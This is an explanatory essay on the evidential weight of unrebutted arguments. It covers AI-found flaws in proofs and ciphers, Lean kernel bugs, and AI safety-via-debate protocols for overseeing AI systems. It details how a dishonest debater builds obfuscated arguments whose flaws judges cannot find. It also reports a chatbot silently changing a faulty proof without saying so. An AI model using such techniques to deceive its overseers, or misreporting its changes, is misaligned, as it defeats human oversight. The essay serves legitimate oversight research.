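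The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to show that the list of finite simple groups is complete. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it by another route. Someone who inferred from 40 years of silence that both the theorem and its proof were correct would have been right only about the theorem. The silence was probably better evidence for the theorem because mathematicians tested its conclusion whenever they used it. A missing group could have turned up in many kinds of work, but only somebody who went back to the 1986 proof would have found the false assertion.

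The signature scheme HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the conclusion itself, that HAWK was as secure as its designers promised, was wrong. Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified an attack with about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to double in size to give the promised security.

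The experts had already looked at the relevant area. Earlier work had shown that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's underlying lattice, but had left open whether anyone could. The researcher who ran the AI agents was not a specialist in lattice cryptography and mostly helped with project management. One agent considered the key idea and rejected it as infeasible, and a second agent made it work. A record showing only that the first agent had examined the idea and found no attack would have been accurate, but it would have misled readers about whether the idea could work.

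Years of survival therefore show only how an argument fared against the critics of those years. Suppose experts find 80% of flaws of some kind. Their silence is then 5 times as likely if the argument is sound as if it has such a flaw, which raises belief in the argument from 50% to 83%. If their methods can't find the remaining flaws, another decade of their silence adds nothing. Suppose a new kind of critic then arrives that can find 70% of the flaws the experts miss. Until it looks, the argument is untested for those flaws, however old it is. If it looks and finds nothing, that result is 3.3 times as likely if the argument is sound, and belief rises to 94%.

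A famous success does not show how often AI models succeed as critics. Measuring that requires a fixed set of problems, such as CryptanalysisBench, a collection of 191 tasks that appeared in July 2026. The Hacker News reports that five AI models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes, and between six and 12 of the full-strength ones. Such a model would probably break a scheme as weak as the easier ones, so its failure to break a scheme is evidence that the scheme is not that weak. Failure to break a full-strength scheme is weaker evidence that the scheme is secure. The full version of AES has survived the first attempts by AI models, which is some evidence in its favour that did not exist a year earlier.

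### When a computer has checked the proof

Mathematicians can sometimes avoid estimating h. In a proof assistant such as Lean, they write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the judge no longer has to wonder whether critics looked at step 61 or would have noticed a bad inference there. But someone still has to run the check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes its author's attempt to compile the 13 million lines of Lean in which Anthropic's AI agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for the result until Anthropic lent him a bigger one.

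The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Developers had already fixed nanoda's bug, and they fixed the kernel's within an hour of the report.

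Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worth the effort, because he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura's partial answer is that a search with an AI system specialised in security found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. A second checker seems to help, provided people keep it up to date.

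Lean's reliability was itself a claim that had gone largely unrebutted. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious bugs in Lean for many years, then a burst of them in 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them. By October, Lean came with four additional proof checkers, as de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, has its own computer-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent, though compiler bugs could still make it accept one. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

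A human still has to decide whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, a^n + b^n never equals c^n. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. An expert would spot this quickly. For the real proof of Fermat's theorem, the people at Anthropic wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and a mathematician can check that line without reading the other 13 million lines.

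Stating the classification of finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. The mathematician behind Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the 26 exceptional groups in it are the right ones. He thinks the best evidence that they are is that the theorem has been proved, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made it false and so impossible to prove. But a mistake that made the theorem weaker could still go unnoticed, so a judge still has to ask who has checked the definitions.

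Readers can also take a correct formal proof as support for a claim it doesn't prove. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper could easily assume so.

Even when the formal statement is right, the written argument may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, whereas the original equals 1. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without mentioning the change and returned a valid proof. Bastounis and colleagues also compared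 OpenAI's paper on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean proof. One estimate in OpenAI's paper assumes control of four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version needs five. They say the Lean code does not verify the paper's intermediate steps, but they do not say that the paper is wrong.

This makes no difference to someone who needs only the final theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse the paper's stronger estimate must still find out whether anyone has checked it. The council would also need more than the formal proof, because a proof assistant could confirm that the dam will hold if the equations and the survey are correct, but not that the builders dug the clay out from under the east bank.

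## Flaws that are too costly to find

Any competent reader might have found the flaw in Kempe's proof, but the flaw in an obfuscated argument is harder to find. An expert may know that the conclusion is false, want to show this, and have the judge's full attention, yet still be unable to say which step is wrong.

### Physics puzzles and lay judges

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran with people in place of AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics question argued before a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One question was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more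 than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

In free-text debates, the dishonest debaters dodged questions and drew attention away from their weak points. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The team therefore made each debater support an answer with two to four sub-claims and let the opponent object to them. Each later round dealt with a single disputed sub-claim from the round before, until the dispute was small enough for the judge to settle, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

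Barnes told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a transcript is convincing only if you assume all the unchallenged answers were correct. When a debate ended with no objection in dispute, Barnes's team told judges to assume there were no other obvious objections that the judges would probably have accepted. The team was fairly sure this instruction was not quite right. The correct inference from a missing objection depends on when debaters choose to object, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

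New rules reduced the evasion, but Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. The honest debater could only reply that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw, so the dishonest debater could win.

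### Water from two pipes

One debate was about whether water would squirt farther from one of two pipes than from the other. Barnes, who played both sides, was confident that without friction the two jets would travel equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued as follows:

1. By Bernoulli's principle, water at a given height has lower pressure where it flows faster.
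2. The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. Water from the pipe with the higher pressure therefore squirts farther.

Bernoulli's principle assumes that the water loses no energy. Barnes already believed that the jets must be equal on that assumption, so the argument for unequal jets had to contain an error. A sound one would have had to mention friction or some other loss of energy. But she could not tell from this which step was false, and the honest debater could not point to one.

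Her own reason for believing the right answer did not involve the pressure in either pipe, so it did not help her find the mistake. An engineer might be in the same position if old records showed that the dam leaked dangerously whenever the water passed a certain level. She could be nearly certain that the 100-step report was wrong and still have no idea where the error was.

The pipe argument is short enough to check in full. Barnes and Christiano built much longer ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, nobody could easily tell which half contained the mistake. A reader of the ball example noticed that the honest debater had doubted every part equally, as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would.

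### Ten checks of a hundred steps

Suppose the dam report, if it is flawed, has exactly one false step, and nobody knows where. The council pays an engineer to check ten of the 100 steps at random. If the report is flawed, she has a 90% chance of missing the false step. Ten clean checks therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A councillor who began at even odds should now be only 53% confident in the report.

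| Steps checked | Chance of missing the false step | Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2 | 67% |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10 | 91% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99% |

By the time the likelihood ratio reaches 10, the council has paid for nearly the whole report, an expense debate was supposed to avoid. A critic who could always tell which half of the remaining steps contained the mistake would find it in at most seven rounds. If she had to guess each time, she would have only about a 1% chance of finding it, and her failure would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.01.

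Random checks work better if the conclusion can be wrong only when many steps are wrong. If the engineers had used enough separate lines of evidence that their conclusion could be false only if at least ten of the 100 steps were false, ten random checks would miss all the false steps at most 33% of the time, and finding nothing would have a ratio of at least 3. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges may be able to trust only arguments in which random checks would find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

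The checker must also be very accurate. Suppose the engineer always recognises a false step but wrongly faults 2% of the good ones. In ten checks she will report a flaw in 18% of sound reports and 26% of flawed ones, so her reporting a flaw should lower belief in the report only from 50% to 41%. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem with their honest arguments. In two of them, the two sides' largest disagreement over a final sub-claim was 96% versus roughly 100%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

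### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct an argument whose flaw is hard to find. Suppose the firm wants to argue that the dam will hold, although it will not. The firm picks a statement that is about 50% likely to be true, such as "the clay under the east bank is less than two metres thick". It then claims that the clay is that thin, and that if it is, the dam will hold. If the clay is that thin, the second claim is false. If the clay is thicker, the first claim is false, but the second counts as true because logicians treat an "if" claim as true when its first half is false. An engineer who knows that the dam will fail, but not how thick the clay is, cannot tell which claim is false.

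The firm then defends each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement for each, which gives four sub-claims, then eight. At every stage, exactly one sub-claim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After seven rounds there are 128 sub-claims, each with a 99.2% chance of being true. The firm does not know which one is false either, so it is not hiding the flaw from its critics.

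Barnes and colleagues describe another method, which spreads a small error across many parts. Suppose both sides know that a wall has 5,008 cracks, but the firm says it has 5,000. The firm divides the wall in half and understates each half by about four cracks, which nobody will notice if both sides can only estimate the number in each half. After ten rounds of halving, there are 1,024 sections, each small enough to count exactly, and the firm's number is wrong for only about eight of them. A critic who guesses which half to pursue each time has about a 0.8% chance of ending at one of those eight.

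### Cheap to claim and intractable to refute

Computer scientists describe the problem by comparing how much computation each side needs. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) develops an example from Barnes and Christiano about a huge number, the product of two secret primes. An efficient test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says that it is prime can divide the range of possible factors into intervals and claim that no interval contains a factor.

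At most two of these claims are false, and making them takes almost no work. Finding a false one is as hard as factoring the number, because anyone who could always find one could divide its interval again and repeat until only the factor was left. For a large enough number, neither debater has nearly enough computing power to do this. If there are a million intervals and the opponent can check a thousand, the ratio for finding nothing is at most about 1.002. The rebuttal probability h is close to zero even though the opponent is competent, motivated and certain that the claim is false.

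*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the opponent can do no better than guess at random. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main reason a debate might give a different answer than expanding every branch would. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) still calls the problem a major obstacle for earlier theoretical work, although a newer protocol avoids it for some kinds of question.

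The problem did not arise in the original theory of debate because the theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues proved that such debaters could help a limited judge answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters are limited too, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which are roughly those for which one side can write out a complete proof short enough to check. The judge then loses most of the benefit of seeing only one path through the argument.

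### Why judges cannot simply reject long arguments

If a council ignored any report with too many steps, or with many steps that nobody can be sure of, it would often ignore sound arguments too. An expert may reach an answer quickly by intuition, then need a very long argument to justify it to a layperson. One of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments, about three icebergs, had more than 20 sub-claims when only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge.

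A dishonest critic can also attack a sound report in the same words an honest critic would use against a flawed one. The critic says that each of the 100 steps is only 99% likely to be right, which implies a 63% chance of at least one false step if the steps are independent. Every step the council checks turns out to be correct, but the critic predicted that nearly every step would be. After ten clean checks, a councillor who accepts the critic's figures should still see a 60% chance of a flaw among the other 90 steps. If the council lets such doubts defeat a report, critics can block any long report, but if it ignores them, dishonest authors can get obfuscated reports accepted.

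### How often this happens

Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, infer from those debates that debaters are likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings.

The experimental evidence is thin, however. Barnes and Christiano published no win rates, and Barnes told AXRP that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had made up several such arguments and judged from these that a person could get good at constructing them with practice. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". The puzzles are meant to be tricky, so specialists who had practised on them might have found errors that these debaters could not.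 But AI models may be better than people at constructing such arguments.

A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that anyone making an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many sub-claims. This is easy in arguments about factoring but may be hard in many other fields, and judges might learn to recognise where it is possible. Someone replied that weaker versions of the problem are common. For example, an adviser who is asked for the best plan may offer one knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one. But an opponent with more time can often find the better plan, so a judge can test whether the answer changes when one side gets more resources. This test doesn't work for factoring, because a partial search gives no hint of where the factor is.

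The blog post *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* objects to argument mapping in general, saying that real debates almost never consist of premises and conclusions that anyone could map. If that is true of the dam report, the model of one false step in 100 is too simple. The report might depend on a doubtful judgement about what counts as dangerous clay, which affects thirty steps without making any of them look false. Ten clean checks would then be even weaker evidence that the report is sound.

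### A shorter argument for the opposite conclusion

The honest debater in the pipe example could have ignored the Bernoulli argument and explained why unequal jets would make perpetual motion possible. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on this reply, because the judge would then have to compare the overall strength of two large arguments. In an unfamiliar field, that is harder than deciding one small claim. Barnes told AXRP that in mechanics she might distrust an argument about forces when a simpler one about energy was available, but in quantum physics she would have no idea which kind of argument was reasonable.

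A contrary argument can still help if it is short enough to check. Suppose one side has a 100-step argument, the other has a 20-step argument for the opposite conclusion, and exactly one of the two is sound. The flawed one has a single false step. The council checks ten steps of each and finds nothing wrong. The chance of this was 90% if the long argument is flawed and 50% if the short one is. If the council began at even odds, it should now be 64% confident in the short argument. If the short argument had only ten steps, the council would have checked them all and could be certain. If both had 100 steps, the checks would not favour either side.

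In the factoring example, the honest debater can offer a proof that the test for primes works. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain a mistake that nobody has found. Barnes answers that the proof is fairly short, so a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor. If nobody has found a mistake, that is therefore good evidence for the proof, even though the lack of a known factor is almost no evidence for the list of intervals. This works only if the honest debater can convince the judge that a mistake would have been easy to find. An expert who can cite only long experience with similar problems may be unable to do that.

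### "There is a flaw, but I cannot find it"

Suppose an engineer tells the council that she cannot find a flaw in the report but thinks there is a 90% chance it has one. Her statement can be evidence against the report even though it identifies no flaw and so is not a rebuttal. If she has no stake in the decision, and would say this about 80% of flawed reports and 10% of sound ones, the council's confidence that the report is sound should fall from 50% to 11%. If the farmers are paying her to stop the project and she would say it about any report, the council's confidence should not change.

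The council can learn more from her record. If her estimates are reliable, about nine in ten of the earlier reports to which she gave a 90% chance of a flaw should have turned out to be flawed. The council can check this only if someone eventually found out whether those reports were flawed, and the flaw in an obfuscated argument may never be found.

Barnes and Christiano let debaters state probabilities and reward them with a scoring rule under which honest probabilities score best on average. If one step in 100 is false, an honest critic will say that each step is 99% likely to be true, while the firm may say 99.99%. A check of one random step will favour the firm 99 times in 100, but the firm loses much more when the checked step is the false one. The critic will score higher over many debates, so the rule could help to train AI debaters, but the firm will usually win when a council makes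 a single decision about a dam.

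## Debate rules that keep refutation affordable

An obfuscated argument wins a debate when the rules require the critic to point to its flaw and finding that flaw takes more work than anyone can do. Computer scientists have tried several other sets of rules and proved that each favours the honest side under certain conditions. A judge who knows those conditions hold can calculate how much weight to give a missing rebuttal. In every version, one AI system, Alice, defends an answer and another, Bob, attacks it.

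### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem assumes debaters who can compute anything and never make a bad move. One of their examples is a dispute over how many primes there are up to some limit, say 2^300, a number with 91 digits. The judge can test whether a single number is prime, but could never test them all.

Alice states the total and says how many primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 300 rounds they are arguing about one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

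Bob can win exactly when Alice's total is wrong, so his failure to win is conclusive. The rebuttal probability h is 1 and the false rebuttal rate f is 0. The judge has done about 300 additions and one test. The same halving works for disputes about a long simulation, if nothing in it is random. Alice gives the simulation's state at the midpoint, and Bob says which half contains the mistake.

Longer debates let the judge settle harder questions. Without help, she can answer only what she can work out herself. If only Alice speaks, the judge can also accept answers that come with a proof short enough to check. If Bob may reply, she can settle questions of the form "is there a statement by Alice that no reply by Bob defeats?", and each further round adds another statement or reply to that form. If longer questions can have proportionately longer debates, the judge can settle every problem in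 the class PSPACE.

But Bob can tell which half of the range has the wrong count only if he can count the primes in it himself. For numbers up to 2^300, the best method that Irving and colleagues mention takes roughly 2^150 steps, which no computer will complete. They call the theorem an analogy and do not expect trained systems to match it.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debate rules under which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation. Suppose solving a problem takes T steps, each simple enough for a person to judge. Alice writes out all T steps. Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Alice loses. Otherwise, she wins.

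If a problem takes T steps to solve, whichever debater is honest needs to do only about T log T steps of work, which is not much more. The judge answers a fixed number of questions, however large T is. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Obfuscation does not help Alice here because Bob can go through all T steps himself, though he must accurately predict what a person would say about each one.

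People often disagree about a single step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version for uncertain judgements. In their example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out any with a clear flaw. If she leaves one out, she must state how likely a person is to call it flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to her figure.

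In a long calculation, tiny errors in these probabilities could add up to a wrong answer. The theorem therefore requires a limit, K, on their effect. If no probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times that amount. The number of human answers grows with the square of K and does not otherwise depend on the length of the calculation, but it can still be huge. With the constants in the written protocol and a K of 1, raters would have to answer the disputed question about 20 million times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used other constants in a computer-checked version of the proof, and a more careful analysis could probably lower the number.

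A bigger limitation is that Alice must write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this may be far longer than the reasoning she actually used. For example, a model might have learned a quick and reliable rule of thumb from its training data, while a full justification of the rule would be about as long as the data. Alice could instead give a short version and expand only the step that Bob disputes, but Bob may be unable to tell which of the short steps is false, which would let an obfuscated argument succeed again.

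The post discusses a rule that lets Bob test whether Alice can do what her argument requires. In the factoring example, where she claims that no interval contains a factor, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about an interval that contains one of them. If the copy says the interval contains no factor, Bob produces the prime and exposes the lie.

A commenter asked why the copy could not just say that it didn't know. The answer was that this would count against Alice only if Bob's question was about as hard as the ones in her argument, and that nobody had found a useful way to make that comparison precise. For some problems in cryptography, Bob cannot even make up a suitable test question whose answer he knows.

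### Probabilities in place of a flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the false sub-claim. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely the claim is to be true. Alice then divides the claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for every combination of them being true or false. She picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one the judge can answer. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she named the wrong direction.

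Suppose Alice defends a 100-step dam report that contains one false step, and neither she nor Bob can find it. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, which gives each step a 99% chance of being true. To gain much, Alice must name a step for which 99% is far off. Only the false step qualifies, and she does not know which one it is. For any other step, Bob's figure is off by one percentage point. Alice therefore loses under these rules when neither side can locate the flaw, whereas Bob lost under the older rules.

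However, Bob could give the same probabilities for a sound report, and an honest Alice would again gain only one percentage point. She needs an argument that is less sensitive to small errors in each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement stability and measure it with a number, ρ (the Greek letter rho). A division of the main claim into sub-claims is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main claim's answer has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

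If all 100 steps must be true, a single error in a random step always overturns the conclusion and gives each step a 1% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100. Now suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Overturning it would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Each favourable study would then have a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

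Stability protects an honest Alice. If Bob gives false probabilities early on, he must eventually either contradict them or face the judge's own answer. Alice then wins back more than she lost, because the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. If no stable division exists, an honest Bob can still keep a lying Alice's average reward low. The protocol therefore rejects some sound arguments but remains safe.

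The 2025 version of the main theorem was flawed because it defined stability using each sub-claim's probability given the answers to others, when it should have used each sub-claim's overall probability. Three researchers found the error, repaired the proof and became co-authors of the corrected paper, dated July 2026.

The corrected theorem guarantees correct answers on nearly all questions of a given kind, but not on every one. Bob's work also grows about eightfold with each sub-claim that Alice adds to a division. Ten sub-claims multiply it by about a billion, so he could never handle a list of 99 studies. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has, so developers would have to find him by training. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with small language models, and neither Bob's probabilities nor Alice's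 rewards reliably improved.

### Rejecting arguments that one error could overturn

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same kinds of problem but requires much less work from Bob, who only has to understand how the parts of Alice's argument fit together and then pick a sub-claim at random.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published studies of a certain clay find that it stays firm under a full reservoir, and she lists 66 that she says support this. A majority is 50, so if her claim is false, at most 49 studies find this, and at least 17 of the 66 on her list do not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking a study she has misrepresented is at least 17/66, or about 26%. For any large number of studies, the chance is at least 1/4 when Alice lists two thirds of them as support.

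If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 studies support her, a single mistake would overturn the majority, but Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the rules, she loses if he shows that her claim depends on every one of the 50, so he doesn't have to search for the mistake.

| Studies that Alice says support her, out of 99 | Fewest false entries if her claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity ρ |
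|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column applies to any way of dividing a claim. Bob checks one sub-claim at random and decides how likely he is to pick each one. Some sets of errors would reverse the conclusion, and each set has some chance of containing the sub-claim he checks. Bob chooses the probabilities that make the smallest of these chances as large as possible. The sensitivity, ρ, is 1 divided by that smallest chance. Mathematicians call it fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate.

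The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If her answers do not imply the claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ. If it exceeds a limit that everyone knows in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with the probabilities from his calculation, and Alice must defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After d rounds the judge answers the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if the judge's answer matches hers.

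The depth, d, is the number of times Alice must divide a claim before she reaches a question the judge can answer directly. For the clay, d might be 3, because the claim depends on studies, each study on samples, and each sample on instrument readings.

Suppose Alice's main claim is false. Her answers to the sub-claims imply it, so some of them must be wrong, and correcting those would reverse the conclusion. By the definition of ρ, Bob draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice must defend another falsehood, and the same reasoning applies one level down. The probability that she is still defending a falsehood after d rounds is therefore at least ρ^(−d), and in that case the judge's answer shows that her claim is false. An honest Alice whose divisions all stay within the limit never loses.

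With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 3, a run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. One clean run is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 64/63, or about 1.016. But the 1/64 bound holds for every run, whatever Alice did in earlier ones, so the ratios multiply. It takes 45 clean runs to double the odds that her claim is true. After 191, the ratio is just over 20, and a judge who began at even odds should be 95% confident.

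| Sensitivity ρ | Clean runs for a ratio of 20, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| 4 | 11 | 47 | 191 |
| 10 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 50 | 149 | 7,488 | about 374,000 |

Each run ends with one question for the judge. If every claim about the clay has 99 sub-claims, there are 970,299 instrument readings at the bottom, and the judge looks at no more than 191 of them. Alice answers 99 sub-claims in each round, or 297 in each run. For a fragile argument of depth 1, the judge would do better to skip the debate and read all 50 studies, which would give the answer, because reaching a ratio of 20 takes 149 random checks.

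Here the judge can use the structure of the argument and the number of runs to calculate a minimum for h, the chance that the critic would find a flaw, which the judge in an ordinary debate has to guess. After 191 runs, h is at least 95%, even if Bob knows nothing about clay. The guarantee covers every individual question, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob has to adapt to the particular Alice he faces.

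The rules favor criticism of the dam report over the report itself. Someone who claims that all 100 steps are true has a division with a ρ of 100, while someone who claims that the report is flawed because step 61 is false, and accepts the other 99, has a ρ of 1. In the second case, only the answer about step 61 can be wrong in a way that matters, so Bob will go straight to it.

The firm could try to make its case sturdier by commissioning nine separate assessments and relying on the majority. If Alice says that all nine find the dam safe when most do not, at least five of her nine answers are false and ρ is only 1.8. But in the next round she must defend one of the assessments, which is probably another long chain of calculations. She therefore needs a sturdy division into sub-claims at every level, and she needs to know the answers to those sub-claims.

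### When no sturdy argument exists

No other set of rules could do much better, at least if the judge can learn only by asking people questions. The proof holds even if the judge can see every sub-claim in the argument, question Alice at will and rely on Bob to be honest. If every division has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the judge accepts a probability e of a wrong verdict, an argument of depth d requires at least (1 − 2e) × ρ^d human answers. For a ρ of 4, a depth of 3 and a 5% error rate, that minimum is 58, and the protocol's 191 is about three times as many.

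However the judge chooses the questions, there is some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion and that the judge is unlikely to ask about. Unless the judge happens to ask about one of them, the debate looks the same whether the claim is true or false.

An argument with 100 steps that must all be true and a depth of 1 needs at least 90 answers. If each step depends on 100 smaller ones, it needs at least 9,000. Legal contracts may often have this structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used contracts to motivate doubly-efficient debate because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. That protocol can handle a fragile contract with very few questions to the judge, but only because Alice writes out a complete justification and Bob reads all of it.

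The lower bound applies to a particular way of dividing a claim, so a judge who faces a fragile argument can ask for the claim to be divided differently. The bound also assumes that the judge can learn a person's answer to a question only by asking it. That assumption is reasonable for matters of taste or expert opinion, but many facts have more structure. The test for primes can show that a huge number has factors without anyone checking any interval. Mathematical proofs are usually fragile because one wrong line can invalidate them, but a computer can check every line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checkable proofs of their mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

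If Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive, the judge has not learned that her claim is false. The loss is evidence against the claim only if she would probably have found a less sensitive argument if the claim were true. For example, an engineer may have only one way to calculate whether a dam will hold, and that calculation may be correct even if it is too sensitive.

### How much of the debate to read

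A judge also needs time to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, across the question and the transcript, to be sure of the right verdict.

A calculation is broken down into elementary operations, each of which turns two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes out the result of every operation, and her opponent, Bob, gives the number of one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, the result of that operation and the two bits that went into it. For a calculation with s operations, the judge reads about log₂(s) + 3 bits. A million operations require 23 bits and a billion require 33, because doubling the number of operations adds one bit to Bob's number.

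Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for everything that debate can efficiently decide. For a question a million bits long, the judge needs to read only about 20 bits. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge cannot decide correctly after reading many fewer, because Bob's message must be able to point to any one of the question's bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would reduce the number by at most three.

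These figures look far better than 191 runs, but they assume that Bob has unlimited computing power and knows exactly which operation is wrong, so his message contains almost everything the judge needs. The sensitivity-based protocol needs the extra runs because Bob doesn't know where the error is.

### What Bob and the judge must get right

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on a suitable opponent, because debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, with the right incentives and with one of them telling the truth. They design protocols without Bob. Alice commits to all her answers by sending a short checksum, so that she cannot change them later to suit the questions. The judge then checks a few answers at random.

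One family of protocols from Chen and colleagues works when a result is robust, meaning it would stay the same if a small fraction of the answers changed. If a result can survive errors in 5% of the answers, it can be wrong only if more than 5% of Alice's answers are false, so 59 random checks that find no errors give a likelihood ratio of at least 20 in its favor. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could often make a task robust by rephrasing a question or by putting it to several people and taking the majority answer. Their method requires a fixed plan for the whole calculation at the start, whereas in debate Alice can divide her claims as she goes. They also cite a proof that no method of this kind works for every calculation, because the judge must check every answer when the result depends on all of them.

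Bob is nearly as dispensable in the sensitivity-based protocol. A simple program could calculate ρ and make the random draw. The judge might prefer the program, because a Bob who wanted Alice to win could pick sub-claims he knew to be true. Doubly-efficient debate relies on him far more. If he reads only half of Alice's steps, or cannot predict what people would say about them, a false step may go unchallenged, and then the judge will never look at it.

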